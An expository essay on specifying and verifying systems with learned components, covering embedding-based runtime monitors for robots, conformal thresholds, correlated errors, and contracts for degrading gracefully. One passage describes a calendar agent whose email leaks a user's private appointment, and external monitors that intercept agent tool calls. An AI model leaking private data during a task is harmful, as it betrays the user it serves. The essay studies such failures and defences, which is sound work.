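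Their essay also states that the probabilistic nature of generative AI does not lend itself to formal specification and proof. This is reasonable for a model's behavior as a whole but too pessimistic about individual outputs. For example, a model can write a mathematical proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The formal statement of the theorem is then a complete specification for the proof, regardless of how the model found it or how often it failed first. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but a computer can then check the proof against it. A claim such as "this image contains a pedestrian" has no equivalent formal statement.

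### Specifying a concept with pictures

Temporal logic has the same difficulty with images. A formula can easily refer to a robot's speed, but a camera doesn't directly measure whether the gripper is holding the object. Engineers usually train an extra detector for each concept and pass its outputs to the monitor. Each detector adds errors, and a new concept, such as dropping the object, may require another detector.

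To avoid these detectors, Kang and his co-authors introduced Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) in *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues, 2025). Its basic statements compare what a system observes with examples of a concept. One example is a rescue robot that must find a possible victim while avoiding fire. Nobody can give the robot the coordinates of either in advance, but an engineer can supply pictures of both. The paper used ETL mainly for planning. The robot predicted what it would see after various sequences of actions and chose the one that best satisfied the formula.

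Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, developed the idea into a runtime monitor in May 2026. An engineer builds a specification in five steps:

1. Choose one or more reference images of the concept, such as an object that the gripper has not grasped.
2. Run them through an encoder, a model already trained on many images, which turns each picture into an embedding. The same encoder processes every new camera frame while the robot works.
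3. Choose a way to measure the distance between two embeddings. If there are several reference images, the monitor can use the distance to the nearest one.
4. Set a threshold. The concept counts as present when the distance is no greater than the threshold.
5. Combine these yes-or-no answers with temporal operators.

The rescue robot's task then becomes:

F(d(z, victim) ≤ ε₁) ∧ G(d(z, fire) > ε₂)

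Here z is the embedding of the current frame, d is the distance, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the thresholds. F means "eventually" and G means "always".

In the 2026 paper's worked example, the specification is that the object always remains ungrasped. Over four frames, the distances from the reference images are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold is 0.409. Subtracting each distance from the threshold gives margins of 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018. (The paper prints the last as −0.019, presumably because of rounding.) The robustness value of an "always" formula is the smallest margin. It becomes negative at the fourth frame, when the gripper grasps the object, so the monitor raises an alert at that frame.

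An alert from an "eventually" formula is less informative, because the value is negative until the robot reaches its goal. Unless the engineer adds a deadline, a negative value could mean either that the robot has not reached its goal yet or that it never will.

### Choosing the threshold

If the threshold is too small, the monitor misses frames that show the concept, and if it is too large, the monitor reports the concept when it is absent. Recall is the share of true cases that the monitor catches, and precision is the share of its reports that are right. One way to set the threshold is to maximize the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1.

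Kapoor and colleagues offer a second method for cases where a miss is worse than a false alarm. It uses conformal prediction, which turns a set of past examples into a statistical guarantee about a new one. The engineer collects calibration runs in which the correct answer for each frame is known. Each run's score is the largest distance among the frames that truly show the concept, so a threshold at least that large catches every such frame in the run.

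The engineer then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes number k:

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

Here n is the number of runs, α is the accepted error level, and the brackets mean "round up". With 19 runs and an error level of 10%, k is 0.9 × 20, or 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score.

If a new run comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The threshold is too small only if the new score lands in one of the top two places, which has a 2 in 20, or 10%, chance of happening. So the monitor has at least a 90% chance of catching every true frame in the new run. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution of distances.

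Stricter guarantees need more data. The formula requires at least 9 runs for an error level of 10%, 99 runs for 1% and 999 for 0.1%, and someone has to establish the correct answers for every run. The guarantee also puts no limit on false alarms, so a monitor that reported the concept in every frame would satisfy it.

### How well the monitors worked

The first test used a simulated car driving in two dimensions, so the team could check the monitor against the car's true position in every frame. They generated 100 runs and used 40 for calibration. With the threshold that maximized F1, the monitor scored 0.85 for reaching a goal and 0.80 for avoiding a zone, and it was right in every run about whether the car had visited two goals in order. For reaching the goal, it also agreed with the true answer in 98.6% of frames. However, the reported precision and recall imply that the car was at the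 goal in only about 5% of frames, so a monitor that never reported an arrival would have agreed about 95% of the time.

Switching to the conformal threshold raised recall for the goal from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79, which is the trade the method is meant to make. For the zone the car had to avoid, recall fell slightly, from 0.94 to 0.92, because the F1 threshold was already lenient there. The difference matters because a missed frame near a hazard is dangerous, while a missed frame at the goal usually causes only a short delay. For a goal, a false report that the robot has arrived may be more dangerous than a missed frame, and the recall guarantee doesn't prevent false reports.

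The second test used simulated robot arms. The team compared ETL with two existing methods, PCA-kmeans and logpZO, which learn what successful runs look like and flag observations that differ from them. The table gives F1 scores:

| Task | ETL, F1 threshold | ETL, conformal threshold | logpZO | PCA-kmeans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0.897 | 0.887 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| Sorting blocks | 0.593 | 0.556 | 0.534 | 0.585 |
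| Picking up and placing an object | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.992 | 0.815 |
| Average | 0.817 | 0.789 | 0.790 | 0.751 |

ETL has the best average with the F1 threshold, but its lead over logpZO disappears with the conformal threshold. An engineer who wants the conformal guarantee therefore can't count on better overall accuracy as well. Sorting was hard for every method.

For real robots, the team used recordings from DROID, a public dataset. On five episodes, ETL had an average F1 of 0.813, against 0.390 for the baseline, Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model used to classify whether the robot had completed each step. ETL got the order of steps right in four of the five episodes, and the baseline did so in two. On the longest task, which had four steps, the baseline had the higher F1, 0.585 to 0.531.

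Five episodes are too few to support a general claim. The baseline is a small model from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of how ETL would do against the vision-language models of late 2026. ETL also had an advantage because its encoder came from a model trained directly on DROID.

In a further DROID test, with 10 episodes for calibration and 15 for evaluation, the monitor did badly on one concept, recognizing when the gripper had released an object. It caught every frame where this was true, but its precision was only 0.162, because an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go. Its agreement with the correct answer was 0.163, which implies that it reported a release in almost every frame. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it still got the order of holding and releasing right in every episode. That perfect score is weak evidence, because a monitor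 that reports a release nearly all the time will report one after almost any hold it detects.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The conformal guarantee assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same source and that their order does not matter. This is a domain assumption, like Jackson's assumption about how far a lift coasts. If a warehouse changes its lighting or starts handling transparent packaging, the robot may encounter distances that were rare or absent in calibration. The 90% figure is then no longer guaranteed, although the monitor will keep producing answers. The calculation cannot detect the change, so someone has to watch for it separately and recalibrate.

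The encoder also has to separate the concepts that the specification distinguishes. If it doesn't, the guarantee still holds, but the threshold may have to be so large that the alerts are useless, as the release test suggests. An engineer who replaces the encoder has to recalibrate the thresholds, even if the reference pictures stay the same, because the new encoder arranges its embeddings differently.

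Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, would avoid specifying behavior in embeddings. They prefer an explicit model of the scene that lists objects, their positions and the relations between them, because they argue that safety requirements concern these things and not a network's internal features. Their approach still needs a learned component to turn images into that list, a layer that ETL is meant to remove, and they accept that the component's errors will carry over. But an engineer can compare an entry such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead" with the video. A distance of 0.427 between embeddings is much harder to check, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot yet fully interpret ETL's basic statements.

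## Dividing a safety requirement among learned and ordinary components

A requirement such as "the car does not hit pedestrians" applies to the whole car, while a partial specification describes only one component. Someone has to decide how much the detector and the brakes must each contribute to meeting the requirement, and what should happen when one of them falls short. With ordinary components, engineers can often conclude that the system works if each part meets its specification and the specifications fit together, but they can't combine accuracy figures for learned components this way.

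### Three models and one bad caption

The captioning program that Kästner and colleagues compare with tax software contains three learned components. A detector finds objects from a vocabulary of 1,000 and gives each a confidence score. A language model turns the detected words into 500 plausible sentences without access to the picture. A ranker then compares the sentences with the picture and picks one. Besmira Nushi and colleagues analyzed the program's failures in a 2017 paper.

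For a photograph with no blender in it, the program wrote "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had reported a blender with low confidence, and the language model built an odd sentence around it, which came only 108th out of 500. The ranker still chose that sentence, although none of its top candidates was much good. All three components contributed to the error, so a team with the budget to improve only one would struggle to decide which.

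In the second failure, the program described a teddy bear on top of a computer, but the picture contained no computer. The analysts corrected the detector's output by hand, removing the computer and raising the confidence for every object in the picture to 1.0. The new caption was worse, describing a person wearing glasses and holding the bear. Kästner and colleagues suggest that the correction put more weight on "glasses", and that the language model scored a person in glasses as more plausible than a bear in glasses.

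In the tax program, fixing a bug may expose another bug, but it should never make the results less correct overall. A learned component, however, may have adapted to the usual mistakes of the component before it, so correcting those mistakes can make the results worse. An engineer who installs a better pedestrian detector therefore has to test the whole car again. Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, combines 18 models, so this means a lot of retesting.

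### Errors that come together

As an invented example, suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of camera frames, and the car hits the pedestrian only if the detector misses five frames in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector detects the pedestrian in every frame or in none, the chance is 10%, which is 10,000 times higher for the same accuracy per frame.

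Even a small correlation between errors can make the detector much more likely to miss a pedestrian in all five frames. Suppose it never sees 1% of pedestrians, perhaps those in dark clothes at night, and misses everyone else independently in about 9.1% of frames. The overall miss rate is still 10%, but the detector misses about 1 pedestrian in 100 in all five frames, a thousand times as many as if all errors were independent.

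The same problem affects backups. Two detectors that each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 will both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million cases if their errors are independent. But detectors trained on the same images may well miss the same people, and engineers can't work out this overlap from the two accuracy figures alone.

### Lessons from feature interactions

Kästner and colleagues compare these difficulties to feature interaction, the unexpected behavior that appears when separately developed components are combined. Telephone engineers ran into it in the 1990s with call forwarding and call waiting, which each work well alone but conflict when someone calls a busy line. Features can also interact outside the software. In a smart home, warm air from the heater may pass the ceiling fan and leave through a window that another device has opened. To specify each device's effect on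 the temperature, an engineer would need to know the layout of the house and how air moves through it.

The paper draws several remedies from this research, starting with testing the complete system as well as its parts. These tests include checks for behavior that should persist however the components are combined. For example, a car's traffic-light detector should still recognize obvious traffic lights when other components filter its input or use a map.

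Isolation limits how components can affect one another. Android apps, for instance, cannot read each other's files, and they communicate through channels that the operating system controls.

Engineers can also choose a default resolution, a rule for settling conflicts that nobody foresaw. For example, if cruise control, emergency braking and the map each give a different speed, the car uses the lowest.

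The lowest-speed rule is attractive for learned components because it does not require a full specification of any of them. The map component cannot make the car go faster than the braking component proposes, no matter how it computes its own speed. But the rule works only if at least one proposed speed is safe. If every component relies on the same detector and the detector misses a pedestrian, even the lowest speed may be too high. The lowest speed is also not always the safest, since a sudden stop on a freeway can cause a rear-end collision.

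Captions have no equivalent of the lowest speed. Kästner and colleagues point out that the ranker can learn to resolve conflicts, for example by giving less weight to sentences about people. That may improve the captions, but it means that another component without a full specification resolves the conflicts.

### Guardrails for language models

Kang and Shaw suggest similar precautions for systems that use a large language model as a component. Other software needs a service to be predictable, reusable and reliable, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time, or write good Python but poor Lua. They propose an interface that specifies the assumptions about the model's input and its expected behavior, along with guardrails against risky behavior and checks on output quality. One checking technique they mention is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software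 looks up relevant documents for the model to use.

They say these measures may be necessary but do not test them. A guardrail that is a language model brings back the problem of correlated errors, because text that misleads the first model may also mislead the second. A guardrail written as ordinary code avoids this problem, provided someone can state the rule it should enforce.

### From a loss to an enforceable rule

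*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, including Kang and Kästner, 2026) shows how to find such rules. It adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method used in aviation and for autonomous vehicles. An analyst using STPA starts with the losses to prevent and works back to the behavior that could cause them. The method concentrates on interactions, so it can find dangers that arise even when no component has failed.

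Their example is an AI agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send email. A user adds an event called "STD treatment appointment" at noon, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The user agrees to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the agent's email about the change discloses the appointment, even though nobody attacked the system and every tool worked as intended.

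The derivation for this case goes as follows:

1. **Value:** The user values privacy.
2. **Loss:** Private information leaks.
3. **Hazard:** The agent includes private information in an email.
4. **Safety requirement:** Notification emails contain only the essential details of the event, such as its time and place. They leave out private information, including personal reasons for the change, unless the user authorizes it.
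5. **Enforceable rule:** The details of an event are private to anyone not attending it, and information derived from them is at least as private. An email must exclude anything private to its recipient.

The last step replaces a judgment that software cannot reliably make, whether an appointment is embarrassing, with a fact it can check, whether Bob is on the attendee list. The resulting rule is stricter than the requirement, since it also hides a harmless lunch from Bob unless the user steps in.

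A second requirement says that the agent must promptly notify the other attendees of any change. It becomes a rule that one email to every attendee must directly follow each calendar update. Here the rule is weaker than the requirement, because sending an email does not mean anyone has read it. By Jackson's rule, the argument also needs a domain assumption that the emails arrive and people check them in time.

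The team wants a program outside the language model to intercept every tool call. It would block forbidden actions, enforce required ones, allow safe ones, and ask the user about the rest. The program needs labels on the data and the tools, so the team proposes extending the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, to make each tool declare what it can do, whether its data are confidential and whether its outputs are trustworthy. Each label then becomes a domain assumption, so if someone wrongly labels an event "public", the agent can leak it without breaking any rule.

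Safety rules can also conflict. One cautious policy in the paper forbids the agent from sending email after it lists the user's events. If the agent lists events to find a scheduling conflict and then moves a meeting, the second rule requires an email that this policy forbids. The paper's more flexible option, hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, would avoid this problem.

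So far Doshi and colleagues have analyzed only a formal model of the design, written in Alloy, a modeling language with a tool that checks every possible run up to a set size. Without the rules, the tool quickly found a run that leaked private data. With the rules, it found no leaks, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify the participants. They report no experiment with a working agent. They plan to build the program that intercepts tool calls, run trials with real tools, and study whether users tire of confirmation requests.

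The analysis is good evidence that the rules can work together, but it does not show that software can apply them to a real language model. A model processes all the text in its context together, so it is hard to tell which words in an email came from which event.

In this design, ordinary software is responsible for privacy, and the learned component only has to be useful. I find this the most promising way to divide a requirement in these papers, but it depends on the kind of harm. A program can stop a leak by blocking the tool call it has to pass through, but there is no action to block when a detector misses a pedestrian.

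### What to promise when an assumption fails

Engineers can write each component's share of a requirement as an assume-guarantee contract, which pairs an assumption about the component's surroundings with a guarantee that the component must meet while the assumption holds. If the assumption fails, the contract allows any behavior. For example, a cruise control whose contract assumes timely sensor messages could hit the car ahead because of a late message and still satisfy the contract.

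To close this gap, Kang, Ganlath and colleagues, in *Contract-Driven Runtime Adaptation* (2024), add a function to the contract:

ω(d_A) = d_G

Here d_A measures how far the assumption has failed, and d_G is the most the component may fall short of its guarantee. In the paper's cruise-control example, the assumption is that information about the car ahead arrives within 100 milliseconds. The guarantee has two parts. The time to collision must stay at 3 seconds or more, and the gap must keep returning to 20 metres or less so that traffic flows well. If the delay rises to 500 milliseconds, d_A is 400, and the software in the example calculates a d_G of 2. It relaxes the gap target to 22 metres so that the car can still meet the 3-second collision limit.

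The team tested the idea in CARLA, a driving simulator. The safety condition was a minimum gap of 5 metres. One car followed another along a 244-metre path while the software delayed its distance readings by 3, 7, 10 or 12 samples. They ran each delay once with adaptation and once without. The following car had one collision and one near-collision without adaptation, and neither with it.

The collision occurs at a delay of 7 samples according to the text, but appears to be at 10 in the graph. The text mentions no collision at 12, the longest delay, so single runs are weak evidence of where the danger begins. The software also failed to find a solution more often as the delay grew. When it failed, it went back to the original gap, so the protection was least dependable at long delays, when it was most needed. A large fixed gap would have been a safer fallback.

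No component in this test was learned. A conventional feedback controller managed the distance, and an optimization program adjusted its target. A learned component would be harder to fit into such a contract. Engineers can measure a delay in milliseconds, but they have no standard unit for how far current camera images differ from the training images, so it is unclear what d_A should be. Kang and colleagues studied only one component and left combining several adaptive contracts to future work.

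*Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (2024), by Chu, Justin Koe, Garlan and Kang, describes a method that also restores the original requirement when conditions improve. They tested it on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. If the vehicle loses sight of the pipe, it must normally regain contact within 5 seconds, but in murky water the software can extend this limit to as much as 15. Across 100 random scenarios, the vehicle inspected an average of 86.10 metres of pipe, compared with 49.63 metres under an existing method, although results with the new method varied more. This system had no learned component either.

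Chu and Garlan warn that their method does not suit safety-critical requirements such as collision avoidance, because those are not negotiable. The cruise-control design likewise gives up a short gap to prevent a crash. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance which requirements the system may relax.

### When a component stops working

In *Resilience of Systems under Maximum Component Deviations* (2025), Hammer, Zhang and colleagues, again including Kang, study what a system can still do when some of its components fail completely and neither send nor receive data. For each requirement, they compute the "property cores", sets of components that are enough to meet the requirement but would no longer be enough if any one were removed.

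They compare two designs for storing hospital MRI scans. In the first, the scanner sends each scan directly to a main database and a backup. This design has two cores, because the scanner needs only one of the databases. In the second, scans go from the scanner to a controller, then to the main database, then to the backup. The only core consists of the scanner, the controller and the main database, because the backup is useless if the main database is down when a scan arrives.

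The team also analyzed four published designs. A smart hospital bed and a smart factory met their resilience criteria, but an electric-vehicle charging network and a power grid did not. The charging network's designers wanted it to work offline, but every core included a global manager that needs an internet connection.

The paper does not describe any of the components as learned, and a learned component often fails differently. For example, a detector that misses a pedestrian keeps sending data that show an empty road, so it would count as available in this analysis.

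### Dividing a probability of failure

Kang does not appear to have published a method for dividing a permitted probability of failure among learned components. No title on CMU SODA's publication list suggests one, but the list is incomplete, since the csauthors database counts at least 102 papers by Kang between 2007 and 2025. One of the 2025 papers is about predicting human error rates. Hammer and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work that assigns each component a probability of failure.

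Property cores could supply part of such a method. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each component in the hospital system is unavailable 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the first design fails to store a scan about 1% of the time and the second about 3%. If the two databases always fail together, because of a ransomware attack, the first design's failure rate rises to about 2%. The cores show which combinations of failures matter, but an engineer still has to find out how often those failures coincide.

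Other researchers can already divide a requirement that is expressed in logic. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) describes an operation called the quotient, which takes a contract for the whole system and one for an existing component, and produces the least demanding contract for the missing component that still lets the system meet its own. For example, if a car must stop within 40 metres of a pedestrian coming into view and the brakes need 30 metres, the detector has to respond within the remaining 10. But that contract requires the detector to respond every time, which no one expects of a learned component. A probabilistic version would have to set how often the detector may fail and account for what else is likely to fail at the same time.
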